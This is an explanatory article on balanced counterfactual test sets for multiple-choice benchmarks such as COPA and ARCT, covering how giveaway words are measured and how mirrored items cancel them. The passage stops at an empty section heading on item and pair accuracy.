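# Balanced counterfactual test sets for multiple-choice benchmarks

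## Why can a model answer a multiple-choice question without reading it?

In many benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare language models, right and wrong answers often differ in their wording. A model that has learned the difference can score above chance without seeing the question. Because of this flaw, researchers build balanced counterfactual test sets, in which multiple-choice questions come in pairs. Both questions in a pair offer the same answers, but the right answer to one is wrong for the other. The sets are called "counterfactual" because one question in each pair describes a changed situation. In 2019, one group applied this idea to a test of argument comprehension, and another applied it to a test of everyday cause and effect.

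The test of cause and effect is the Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA). One of its items begins: "The woman hummed to herself. What was the cause of this?" The two possible answers are "She was in a good mood" and "She was nervous". The stem is the part that poses the problem, here the sentence about humming and the question after it. The candidate answers are the options. The correct option, here the good mood, is the key, and a wrong option, here the nervousness, is a distractor. COPA's terms are "premise" for the sentence in the stem and "alternatives" for the options.

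### The COPA benchmark

Melissa Roemmele, Cosmin Adrian Bejan and Andrew Gordon published COPA in 2011 to measure commonsense causal reasoning, the ability to judge the likely cause or effect of an everyday event. They wrote 1,000 items by hand, half asking for a cause and half for an effect. Goodwin, Rink and colleagues, who entered two systems in the first public competition on the benchmark, report in *UTDHLT* (2012) that the topics came from personal stories on weblogs and a Library of Congress list of subject terms for pictures.

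*SemEval-2012 Task 7*, by the competition's organisers, Gordon, Kozareva and Roemmele (2012), describes how the authors checked the items. Human raters' agreement was 0.965 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The authors replaced the 26 items on which two raters disagreed. They then randomly split the items into a development set and a test set of 500 each, and randomised whether the correct answer came first or second, so that a guesser can expect to get 50% right.

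The distractor is the hardest part of an item to write. Early programs for the task mostly counted how often words from the stem and the option occur near each other in large bodies of text, and COPA was designed to make such counting fail. *From Test-Taking to Test-Making* (Roemmele and Gordon, 2024) explains that a distractor therefore has to belong to the same scene as the stem without being a clear cause or effect of it. For example, the options after "The man lost his balance on the ladder" are that he fell off the ladder and that he climbed up it. Word counts help little there, and the best programs of 2012 scored around 65%, compared with 99% for people.

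This precaution addresses the link between a stem and its options, but not overall differences between the text of keys and the text of distractors. A program can learn those differences by training on the items themselves. The 2012 competition supplied no separate training set, but Goodwin and colleagues still trained a classifier on the development questions, and later researchers trained language models on them. In *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, Kavumba and colleagues (2019) trained RoBERTa, a language model from that year, on COPA's options with every stem removed. It picked the key 59.6% of the time. Without the stem there is no event to explain, so any reliable gain over 50% has to come from the options themselves.

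### How wording gives the answer away

The differences arise because writers choose different words for a right answer, which only has to fit the stem, than for a wrong one, which has to be wrong and still sound sensible. Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, found this even when the same person wrote both answers. In the Story Cloze task, a set of short stories with a right and a wrong last sentence, the wrong endings were slightly shorter, with fewer pronouns and more negative language. They thought COPA was better protected because its writers were told to be as brief as possible and to avoid slang and proper names. Their style classifier scored only 53.2% on COPA, but RoBERTa later scored 59.6%, which suggests that the instructions reduced the problem without removing it.

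Researchers know the problem best from natural language inference (NLI), in which a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses one of three labels. The label is entailment if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, contradiction if it is definitely not true, and neutral if it might be true. The hypothesis resembles a multiple-choice option because somebody wrote it to be right or wrong, although the labels a program chooses from are the same for every NLI item.

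Two large collections, SNLI and MultiNLI, dominated the field in 2018. To build SNLI, the Stanford corpus of about 550,000 pairs, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one new sentence for each label. MultiNLI, with about 425,000 pairs, extended this approach to other kinds of text, including fiction, letters and telephone speech. If the label depended only on how the two sentences relate, a program given only the hypothesis could do no better than always guessing the most common label, which is right about 35% of the time.

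Two groups tested this in the same year with hypothesis-only classifiers, programs that never see a premise in training or in testing. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used fastText, an off-the-shelf program that treats a text as a bag of single words and adjacent word pairs. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a neural network that reads the words in sequence. Their results, in per cent correct, were close to each other:

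| Collection | Commonest label | fastText | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| MultiNLI, new genres | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

A program that uses little information about word order and none from the premise can label two thirds of SNLI examples correctly. MultiNLI's wider range of genres lowers the accuracy, but it remains 17 to 20 points above the baseline.

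Gururangan and colleagues call the patterns behind these scores annotation artefacts, and they suspect that most come from habits that let workers write quickly. One SNLI caption describes a woman who sells bamboo sticks and talks to two men on a loading dock. The entailed sentence mentions only "at least three people", the neutral one adds that the woman is providing for her family, and the contradiction contains the word "not". The same habits appear throughout the corpus. General words such as "animal" and "outdoors" point to entailment, modifiers such as "tall" and "sad" to neutral, and "nobody" and "no" to contradiction. Length is also a clue, since the median neutral hypothesis has nine words or punctuation marks, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer.

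"Sleeping" is another sign of contradiction. Poliak and colleagues noticed that the captions mostly describe people doing something, so a worker who needed a false sentence could write that the person was sleeping for almost any caption, and the task didn't reward a less obvious choice. The instructions may also have taught some of these habits. The worked example shown to SNLI's crowd workers turned two dogs running through a field into "animals outdoors", and its neutral sentence had puppies running "to catch a stick", the kind of added purpose that later marked the neutral class.

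How a dataset was built seems to matter, though the evidence is mixed. Poliak and colleagues ran their classifier on ten datasets and beat the baseline of always guessing the most common label on six. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets for which people had written the hypotheses. The classifier did no better than the baseline on three of the five datasets for which people had only judged existing pairs. They declined to draw a general rule from this, because the classifier also beat the baseline on some datasets that a program had generated from older data.

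A good score on partial input can reflect ordinary knowledge of the world as well as accidents of wording. In one collection, the classifier correctly guessed that a sentence calling experts sentient was true and that one calling a campaign sentient was false. Anyone could make those guesses without a premise if they had some idea of what experts and campaigns are. Somebody has to look at the items to tell whether a score comes from such knowledge or from the wording.

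Language models also produce artefacts when they write the hypotheses. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave the instructions for SNLI's crowd workers to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B and had the models write hypotheses for a third of the training captions. Hypothesis-only classifiers scored between 86% and 96% on the models' sentences, compared with 72% on the human ones. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appeared in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions. Even a classifier trained only on human sentences did better on GPT-4's sentences (88%) than on new human ones. GPT-4's sentences apparently contain many of the crowd workers' patterns in a more regular form.

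Teachers are already familiar with these problems. The University of Minnesota's *How to Write Test Questions* advises exam writers to keep options similar in length, not to overqualify the correct answer, and not to use "never" or "always" to make an option wrong. WGU Labs' *Test-Taking Savvy Isn't Knowledge*, an article on AI-written exam questions, recommends removing the question stem as a check. If someone who doesn't know the topic can still find the correct answer, the question is probably measuring skill at taking tests.

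### What a high score can mean

Researchers often call this kind of success a Clever Hans effect. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed able to perform simple mental tasks but, as Oskar Pfungst described in 1911, relied on cues its handler gave unintentionally. Benjamin Heinzerling's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* (The Gradient, 2019) brought the comparison to a wider audience of language researchers. Benchmark writers likewise give away answers without knowing it. Heinzerling advises routinely testing any new dataset by withholding part of the input, since a model that still does well must have found a shortcut.

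Such a test shows that a shortcut exists and that some model can learn it, but not whether another model uses the shortcut when given the whole item. That other model might have learned the intended skill and not need the shortcut.

A model that answers 90% of COPA's test items correctly may be judging causes and effects, as the benchmark intends it to. Part of the score may also come from cues in the wording of the options, or the model may remember the items and their keys from its training text. Memorisation is a real possibility for COPA, because Gordon offers both the development and the test set for download on the benchmark's official web page, *Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA)*, and relies on competitors to behave ethically. When Roemmele and Gordon measured 97.6% for Llama 2 70B on the test set, they warned that the models in their study might have seen the items in training.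 Removing the stem does not rule out memorisation, since the options alone could be enough to identify a memorised item. A score above chance on options alone can therefore come from cues, memory or both.

Cues in the wording also differ from a preference for a position. A model may tend to pick whichever option comes first or is labelled A, regardless of what the option says. Randomising the order removes most of this preference's effect on the total score, so a model that always chose the first option in COPA would score about 50%. The model then loses points on items where the key comes second, and a researcher can expose the preference by swapping the options and asking again. Swapping the options does not remove a cue in the wording. In the item about the humming woman, the word "a" is part of "She was in a good mood" wherever that sentence appears, and in COPA's development set "a"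 occurs more often in keys than in distractors.

Gururangan and colleagues saw a difficulty with deleting every item that contains a suspicious word. If all contradictions with the word "no" are removed from an NLI collection, the remaining "no" appears mostly in neutral and entailed sentences and becomes a cue for those labels instead. They also pointed out that an artefact does not make any single item incorrect. The problem is its uneven distribution across labels, and they suggested that balancing artefacts might be better than trying to eliminate them.

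COPA items have only two options, so a mirrored item is a simple way to do this. It keeps both options and changes the stem so that the distractor becomes the key. For the item about the humming woman, Kavumba and colleagues wrote the new stem "The woman trembled", which makes "She was nervous" the right answer. Across the two items, the word "a" then appears in one key and one distractor.

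## How are giveaway words found and measured?

To learn whether a word such as "a" gives answers away, a researcher can count how often it appears in correct and incorrect options. Niven and Kao (2019) turned this count into three measures in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*. They wrote the measures for the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT), which they balanced the same year, but the measures work for any benchmark with two options.

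### Three measures for a single word

The applicability of a word is the number of items in which it appears in one option and not in the other. Items with the word in both options don't count, because it can't help anyone choose between them. Productivity is the share of the applicable items in which the option with the word is the key. Coverage is the share of all items that are applicable. For a word $k$ in a set of $n$ items, the formulas are:

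$$\alpha_k = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\exists j,\ k \in T_j^{(i)} \wedge k \notin T_{\neg j}^{(i)}\right]$$

$$\pi_k = \frac{1}{\alpha_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\exists j,\ k \in T_j^{(i)} \wedge k \notin T_{\neg j}^{(i)} \wedge y_i = j\right]$$

$$\xi_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{n}$$

Here $\alpha_k$ is applicability, $\pi_k$ productivity and $\xi_k$ coverage. $T_j^{(i)}$ is the set of words in option $j$ of item $i$, $\neg j$ is the other option, and $y_i$ is the number of the key. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

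A made-up set of five items shows the arithmetic. The stems play no part in it, so the table leaves them out.

| Item | Key | Distractor | "a" is in | "the" is in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | He missed the bus. | He packed a lunch. | distractor | key |
| 2 | She found a coin. | She locked the door. | key | distractor |
| 3 | They lit a fire. | They watered the plants. | key | distractor |
| 4 | He called a doctor. | He hired a cook. | both | neither |
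| 5 | It began to rain. | It was noon. | neither | neither |

The word "a" separates the options in items 1, 2 and 3, so its applicability is 3 and its coverage is 3/5, or 60%. It appears in the key in items 2 and 3, so its productivity is 2/3, or 67%. "The" has the same applicability and coverage, but its productivity is only 1/3 because it appears in the key only in item 1.

A model can use "the" just as well as "a", because always picking the option without "the" gives the right answer in two of the three applicable items. With two options, a productivity of 33% is therefore as useful as one of 67%, and only a word at exactly 50% is useless. This symmetry doesn't hold with four options, because a word found only in keys identifies the correct answer, while a word found only in distractors rules out only some of them.

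Coverage limits how much a word can add to the total score. A program that uses one word to choose answers wherever it applies, and guesses everywhere else, has an expected accuracy of $\frac{1}{2} + \xi_k\,|\pi_k - \frac{1}{2}|$. For either word in the toy set, this is 60%.

*When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* gives the three measures for the five words with the highest coverage in COPA's 500 development items. The last column applies the formula for a one-word rule:

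| Word | Applicability | Productivity | Coverage | Accuracy of a one-word rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 106 | 57.5% | 21.2% | 51.6% |
| the | 85 | 38.8% | 17.0% | 51.9% |
| to | 82 | 40.2% | 16.4% | 51.6% |
| was | 55 | 61.8% | 11.0% | 51.3% |
| in | 47 | 55.3% | 9.4% | 50.5% |

The most useful word is "the", although it indicates the distractor. But none of these words would raise a program's accuracy two points above guessing.

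The word "not" was a stronger cue in ARCT. Each ARCT item gives a claim and a reason and asks which of two warrants (unstated assumptions) links them. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the distractor is that they all do. Across the dataset, Niven and Kao found that "not" had a productivity of 61% and a coverage of 64%, so following it where it applies and guessing elsewhere would give an accuracy of about 57%.

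The word "not" had a productivity of 65% and a coverage of 66% in the training items, but a productivity of only 52% and a coverage of 77% in the test items. A model could therefore learn a strong preference for "not" in training and gain little from it in the test. A researcher who looked only at the figures for the whole dataset would overestimate how much of a test score the word can explain.

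### Could the imbalance be chance?

In a small dataset, a word can appear more often in keys by luck. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard statistic to check this:

$$z = \frac{p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

In a two-option benchmark, $p$ is the word's productivity and $p_0$ is 0.5, the productivity of a word that carries no information. $n$ is the word's applicability, not the size of the dataset. The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of a chance deviation, so $z$ is the number of standard errors between $p$ and $p_0$. For "a" in COPA, the deviation is 0.075 and the standard error is 0.049, so $z$ is about 1.5. For the other words, $z$ is 1.8 for "was", 0.7 for "in", −1.8 for "to" and −2.1 for "the".

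By chance alone, about one word in twenty scores beyond 1.96 in either direction. "The" passes that threshold, but a researcher who tests many words must expect some to pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the accepted error rate by the number of tests. Even if COPA had only these five words, the threshold would rise to 2.58, and "the" would fall below it.

Productivity alone can mislead even more when a word is rare. "Mother" has a productivity of 75% in COPA, but it could reach that figure by appearing in the correct answer in three of four applicable items, which would give a $z$ of only 1. By contrast, "not" is applicable in about 800 of ARCT's 1,210 training items and has a $z$ of about 8.5, far more than chance could plausibly produce.

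Gardner and colleagues ran the test on all 28,000 words in SNLI, with $p_0$ at one third because there are three labels. They accepted an overall error rate of 1%, which puts the threshold for each word at about 5. A very large number of words still exceeded it. Many were common words with a slight imbalance, such as "for" and "to", which occur more often than expected with the neutral label. Earlier studies had mostly looked for strongly skewed words and missed these.

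Slightly skewed words also affect models. Gardner and colleagues took a model trained on SNLI and gave it single words as inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest $z$ to the 50 with the lowest. The model gave that label a higher probability for the high-$z$ words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. One-word inputs are unnatural, as they acknowledge, so the result may not carry over exactly to whole sentences.

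### Why more data does not remove a cue

Setting $p_0$ at chance level assumes that a word on its own should carry no information about the answer. Gardner and colleagues use this assumption to define a competency problem, a task in which no single feature of the input, such as the presence of a word, makes any label more likely than another. They argue that understanding language is a competency problem because meaning depends on how words combine. For example, "amazing" appears mostly in favourable film reviews, but it can also appear in hostile ones, so a competent reader doesn't judge a review by that word alone.

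Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this definition treats very different correlations alike. Suppose restaurant reviewers tend to like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" go with praise. Swapping "the pizza" for another subject usually doesn't change the verdict, but swapping "amazing" for "greasy" reverses it. Both cases look the same in word counts. Eisenstein also uses a small artificial grammar to show that words correlate with labels even when no writer is biased, unless negation is perfectly balanced. He concludes that researchers need knowledge of the subject to decide which correlations are a problem. In COPA that decision is fairly easy for "a" and "the", since neither article makes an event a more likely cause.

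Gardner and colleagues also propose a simple model of how biased writing creates such cues. Imagine a writer whose drafts include 100 keys and 100 distractors with the word "a". The writer keeps all the keys but rejects each of the distractors with probability $r$ and writes something else instead. On average, 100 keys and $100(1-r)$ distractors with "a" remain, so the share of keys among them is

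$$p = \frac{100}{100 + 100(1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

$p$ rises from 50% if the writer rejects nothing to 100% if the writer rejects every such distractor. COPA's figure of 57.5% for "a" corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.26, as if the writers had discarded about a quarter of the distractors containing that word. Gardner and colleagues suggest only that the outcome is similar, not that people write this way.

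The formula does not include the number of items. If the same people write more items with the same habits, $p$ stays the same, while the standard error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. In a COPA ten times as large, "a" would still have a productivity of 57.5%, but its $z$ would rise from 1.5 to 4.9. The cue would be equally strong but easier to detect, both for a statistician and for a model in training. Likewise, far fewer words pass the test in a random sample of about a quarter of SNLI than in the full dataset. Hiring more writers helps only if their habits differ enough to cancel out, which shared instructions make less likely.

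### Testing all the cues at once

COPA has only 500 development items, too few to confirm weak cues one by one. An options-only test avoids this problem because the model can combine all the cues it finds. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the general procedure, also used for hypothesis-only classifiers in NLI, of keeping only one part of every example and training a new model on it.

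RoBERTa averaged 59.6% on COPA over three runs of this procedure. If a single run on the 500 test items had given that score, its $z$ under the formula above would be about 4.3. This is one test, so it needs no correction for testing many words.

The item about the humming woman shows how weak cues combine. "She was in a good mood" contains "a" and "in", and "She was nervous" contains neither. "Was" appears in both, so it doesn't help. In COPA's development set, an option with "a" is correct 57.5% of the time, which is odds of 1.35 to 1. The odds for "in" are 1.24 to 1. If the two cues were independent, a program could multiply these odds to get 1.67 to 1, a 63% chance that the first option is correct. But "in" and "a" often occur together, so the true gain is probably smaller.

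Cues can also add up when they apply to different items. If no two of the five words in the COPA table applied to the same item, following all five would give an accuracy of about 57% on the development set. The words do overlap, but RoBERTa can also use hundreds of rarer words, as well as word order and length.

The contrast is sharper in ARCT. Following "not" alone would give an accuracy of about 51.5% on the test items. Niven and Kao trained BERT, the 2018 language model on which RoBERTa is based, on the warrants alone, and its accuracy over 20 runs had a median of 67.5% and a maximum of 71.2%. They found weaker cues in other common words, such as "is", "do" and "are", and in pairs such as "will not". "Not" also played a smaller part in the items that were easy for BERT than in those that were easy for two simpler models, apparently because BERT had learned when to ignore its strongest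 cue and use others.

*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) measured how many words such a model needs. It used naive Bayes, a simple method that multiplies the evidence from individual words, much as in the example above. On SNLI's human-written hypotheses, a classifier using only the ten most informative words did barely better than always guessing the most common label, while one using the full vocabulary reached 64% accuracy. On hypotheses written by language models, ten words were enough for more than 60%. A short list of suspicious words would therefore reveal most of the problem in the machine-written data but very little of it in the human-written data.

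### What each method misses

Counting single words can miss a cue. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give an example with four phrases, in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once with each label, so each has a productivity of 50%, but a model that memorises the pairs gets every phrase right. It would then fail on "not very good", because it has learned that "very good" is positive. Counting pairs as well would reveal this cue, but can still miss cues that depend on longer combinations.

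An options-only model can learn such combinations, but its score doesn't show what it has learned. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) instead tested TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, with a classifier that uses only six features of an answer, covering negation, hedging, length and word variety. It picks the correct answer 68.9% of the time, and this falls to 62.5% when they remove the count of negations. They add that negation is often the natural way to reject a misconception, so its role needs careful interpretation.

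In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, on the options alone and reached 83% on the same two-option version of TruthfulQA. The model evidently uses information in the answers that the six readable features don't capture. It may do so partly by drawing on knowledge about the world.

The score also depends on how researchers run the test. Chandak and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B without the questions on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions with ten options. The model scored 41% after training on the options and 23% with prompting alone, while guessing would give 10%. Prompting alone therefore showed less than half of the gain over chance. Any single model's score is a lower bound on how much the options reveal, because another model might score higher.

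A high score can also be harmless. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) discusses an item whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might take a shortcut and pick the can because it is the only drink, or it might infer that the question is probably about recycling and answer that correctly. To distinguish the two, *BenchMarker* gives the options to three strong language models, takes a majority vote on the answer, and has the models guess the missing question. It reports a shortcut only if the answer is right and the guessed question differs from the real one. Deciding whether two questions match takes judgement, and its best automatic judge agreed with human annotators 82% of the time.

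Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether a model still follows such cues when it sees the whole input. They took SNLI examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based classifier had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premise so that the same hypothesis needed a different label. A RoBERTa model that was trained on ordinary SNLI data and saw both sentences was right on 76% to 90% of the edited examples for five of the six possible label changes, but on only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. The model clearly used the premise most of the time, even though its training data contained strong cues in the hypotheses.

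### Sorting items into Easy and Hard

Researchers can also sort test items with an options-only model to look for signs that another model depends on cues. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* labels a COPA test item Easy if RoBERTa picked the correct answer from the options alone in all three runs, each with a different random seed, and Hard otherwise. This gave 190 Easy items and 310 Hard ones. A model that relies on wording should do better on the Easy items than on the Hard ones.

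Some items are in the Easy subset only because RoBERTa answered them correctly by chance. Three random guesses between two options are all correct one time in eight, so guessing alone would put about 62 of the 500 items there. Nobody can tell which items these are, and they make the two subsets less distinct. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, reused the COPA subsets as items with and without cues, but for new splits they required only a majority of runs to be correct. With three runs and two options, random guessing passes this looser rule half the time.

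The Hard items aren't free of cues either. An average run solved 298 of the 500 items (59.6%). These include the 190 Easy items, so the run solved only 108 of the 310 Hard items, or 35%. This figure is low partly because the selection rule removes every item that all three runs got right, but pure guessing would still score 43% on the remaining items. Many Hard items probably contain wording that points to the distractor, which would lead a model that follows cues to answer them wrong.

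The subsets may also differ in ways unrelated to wording habits. One older program, which used word statistics from a large body of text and was never trained on COPA's items, also did better on the Easy subset. Perhaps some keys describe generally more plausible events, which would help both an options-only model and a program that reads the stem.

Finally, a Hard item can contain a shortcut that depends on a small part of the stem. Feng and colleagues gave a hypothesis-only model for SNLI one extra word, the last noun of the premise. Its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%, so it solved 15% of the examples previously counted as hard. In one of them, the noun "camera" was enough for the model to label "The young boy is crying" a contradiction, probably because children in the training captions usually smile at cameras.

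## How do mirrored items cancel giveaway words, and how are pairs scored?

Let $p$ be the stem of an item with options $a_1$ and $a_2$, where $a_1$ is the key. Its mirrored item has the stem $p'$ and the key $a_2$. In a balanced set, every item belongs to such a pair. The giveaway words stay in the options, but they no longer help anyone find the key.

### Why the cues cancel

If a word appears in both options of a mirrored pair or in neither, the pair adds nothing to the word's applicability. If it appears in only one option, that option is the key in one item and the distractor in the other, so the pair adds two applicable items and the word marks the key in exactly one of them. Every applicable word in the set therefore has a productivity of exactly 50%, whatever its productivity was in the original items.

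In COPA, the word "a" is applicable in 106 of the 500 development items and marks the key in 61 of them, or 57.5%. The mirrored items contain the same 106 pairs of options with the keys exchanged, so "a" marks the key in 45 of them. Balanced COPA combines the two halves, so it has 212 applicable items, and "a" marks the key in 106. Its coverage is still 21.2%, but its productivity is 50%. In the mirrored half alone, productivity would be 42.5%. A researcher needs both halves because a model that had learned the original cue would score below chance on the mirrored half and look worse than it is.

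The same argument applies to any fixed rule $f$ that chooses between two options from their text alone, not just to rules that count words. The options are the same in both items, so $f$ picks the same one twice and is right exactly once. This holds for a rule about length or tone, for one that treats "not bad" as praise, and for a large neural network that combines thousands of weak cues. It also holds for a model that has memorized an original item by its options, since it will pick the old key again in the mirrored item. When Niven and Kao tested BERT on only the options in their balanced version of ARCT, its mean accuracy was 50.1% and its best run reached 50.2%, compared with a median of 67.5% on the original test items.

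### What the argument requires

The order of the options must not give the rule any extra information. If the mirrored item lists its options in reverse, the key stays in the same place, and a rule that always picks the first option gets both items right or both wrong. A researcher can avoid this by keeping the order the same within each pair, or by using a model whose answers don't depend on order. The BERT and RoBERTa models in the two 2019 studies met this condition because they scored each option separately and chose the one with the higher score. When a chatbot reads both options in one prompt, their order can affect its answer.

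Both items of a pair also have to go into the same training, validation or test set. If a researcher trains a model on the original and tests it on the mirrored item, the training options are no longer balanced, and a model that has memorised the original's answer will choose the wrong one in the test. For this reason, *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* kept pairs together when splitting Balanced COPA into 90% training and 10% validation data.

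Balancing the test data has a different effect from balancing the training data. Niven and Kao balanced ARCT's validation and test sets. A model trained on the original ARCT items may still prefer options with "not", but this preference doesn't raise its score on the balanced test. Kavumba and colleagues balanced the COPA items used for training and left the test set as it was. Their models could learn nothing useful from the options alone, but a model that had picked up a cue elsewhere could still use it to score higher on the test.

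### Negating the claim in ARCT

ARCT's design already contained the material for mirrored items. In *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues collected readers' comments on 188 New York Times debates about yes-or-no questions. They wrote two opposing claims for each debate, for example that declawing a cat should be illegal and that it should be legal. Crowd workers then identified which claim a comment supported and summarised the reason it gave. One comment opposed declawing because cats need their claws for defence and instinct.

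An argument of this kind leaves its warrant unsaid. Habernal and colleagues take the term "warrant" from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. To find the warrant, they had workers start with the opposite claim and explain how the same reason could support it. For example, workers might say that most house cats don't face enemies, so they can do without claws. This explanation, called the alternative warrant, became the distractor. Workers then changed it as little as possible to make it support the original claim. The result was the correct warrant, that most house cats do face enemies. Adding or removing a "not" is one of the easiest such changes, which may be why the word became such a common cue.

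Let $R$ be the reason, $C$ the claim, $W$ the warrant and $A$ the alternative warrant. The procedure gives two lines of argument:

$$R \wedge W \rightarrow C \qquad\qquad R \wedge A \rightarrow \neg C$$

The arrow means "makes plausible", since everyday arguments are rarely strict proofs. In the original item, the stem consists of $R$ and $C$, and the key is $W$. If the stem is changed to $R$ and $\neg C$, the second line makes $A$ the key, while $W$ supports the wrong claim. To mirror an item, a researcher therefore only has to negate the claim and exchange the key and the distractor. Niven and Kao illustrate this with the item about Google, whose parts run roughly as follows:

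| | Original item | Mirrored item |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Nobody has to use Google | Nobody has to use Google |
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly | Google is a harmful monopoly |
| Key | Other search engines do not send users on to Google | Every other search engine sends users on to Google |
| Distractor | Every other search engine sends users on to Google | Other search engines do not send users on to Google |

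In the original item, people can choose not to use Google, *and since* other search engines don't send them back there, the choice is real and Google is not a harmful monopoly. In the mirrored item, people can choose not to use Google, *but since* every other search engine sends them back, the choice is worthless and Google is a harmful monopoly. Being able to choose is now a concession instead of a reason, but the argument still makes sense. The option with "not" is correct in the original item and wrong in the mirrored one.

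Mirroring the items took little new writing. Every debate already had two opposing claims, so most of the negated claims that Niven and Kao needed were already in the dataset, and a native English speaker negated the rest. Habernal and colleagues' workers had also checked whether each alternative warrant fitted the reason and the opposite claim, and 3,791 of 5,342 passed. But the approach works only if an alternative warrant exists, and Habernal and colleagues found that for some arguments, any attempt to reach the opposite claim from the same reason produces nonsense or a rebuttal of the reason. They started with 5,000 comments and ended with 1,970 items.

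Habernal and colleagues had added the mirrored items to their training set, but not to their test set. Their models then did no better than guessing on the original test. The researchers suspected that the opposing claims were too similar in wording for the models to tell apart.

### Writing a new premise in COPA

COPA has no comparable rule. One of its items says that the stain came out of the shirt and asks for the cause. The correct answer is "I bleached the shirt" and the distractor is "I patched the shirt". Negating the premise doesn't make the distractor correct, because patching the shirt doesn't explain why a stain did not come out. An ARCT distractor supports the opposite claim, but a COPA distractor only has to be a poor explanation of the event in the premise.

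Someone therefore has to write a new premise that the distractor does explain. For the shirt, it is "The shirt did not have a hole anymore", which makes patching the obvious cause and bleaching a poor one. Five fluent English speakers wrote 500 such premises for Balanced COPA.

Giveaway words in the options cancel equally well in both benchmarks, but the paired stems match more closely in ARCT than in COPA. Two paired ARCT stems share the reason and differ mainly in a negation, so a model that gets only one right has probably failed to follow how the negation changes the argument. Two paired COPA stems can describe quite different events, so a model might get only one right because its training text contained more about stains than about holes.

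Researchers can also look for pairs among existing questions. In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) searched 7,611 questions from six commonsense benchmarks for pairs in which each question's key was also a distractor in the other, allowing for small differences such as "rain" and "rainfall". They reduced the options in both questions to the two keys. They then used graph matching to select as many pairs as possible without using any question twice. This produced 820 questions, none of which needed a new stem.

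### More than two options

An item with four options needs four stems, each making a different option correct. A fixed rule based only on the options picks the same option every time, so it gets exactly one of the four items right, the 25% expected from guessing. A word that appears in one option is in the correct answer for one of the four stems, and a word that appears in two options is in the correct answer for two, so neither is more common in correct answers than in the options as a whole.

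Two stems don't fully balance a set of four options. Two of the options are each correct once, but the other two are never correct, and their wording may still give them away as distractors. A player who sees only the options and can rule out both of these scores 50%, where chance is 25%, because each remaining option is correct in one of the two items. A player who can rule out only one of them and guesses among the other three scores 33%.

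In general, if $s$ of the $m$ options are each the key once, a player who recognises those $s$ options scores $1/s$, while guessing gives $1/m$. For four options:

| Stems per set of options | Best possible options-only score | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (an ordinary item) | 100% | 25% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 33% | 25% |
| 4 | 25% | 25% |

These are upper limits, since real cues rarely identify every permanent distractor (an option that is never correct). Balepur and Rudinger avoid the problem by removing all such options from their pairs.

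*CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark with five options per question, comes closer to full balance. Crowd workers saw a word such as "river" and three related places, "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley". They wrote three questions, each with a different one of these places as the answer. One question asked where you can stand to see water falling without getting wet, and the answer was "bridge". The workers then added two more distractors to each question, one from a database of related concepts and one of their own. For the bridge question, these were "stream" and "bottom".

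The three shared options are balanced, but the added ones are always wrong, so a player who could spot them would score 33% by guessing instead of 20%. The balance among the shared options is probably imperfect too, because the team checked questions individually and discarded about 15% of them, which must have left some sets with only one or two questions.

CommonsenseQA also shows the effect of splitting related questions between the training and test sets. BERT scored 55.9% when Talmor and colleagues divided the questions at random, so that a "river" question in the test set could have a related question in the training set. It scored 63.6% when they kept all questions about the same word in the same set. BERT did worse when it had trained on related questions, which fits the idea that a model memorises "bridge" as the answer for rivers and then picks it when the answer is "valley".

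### Item accuracy and pair accuracy

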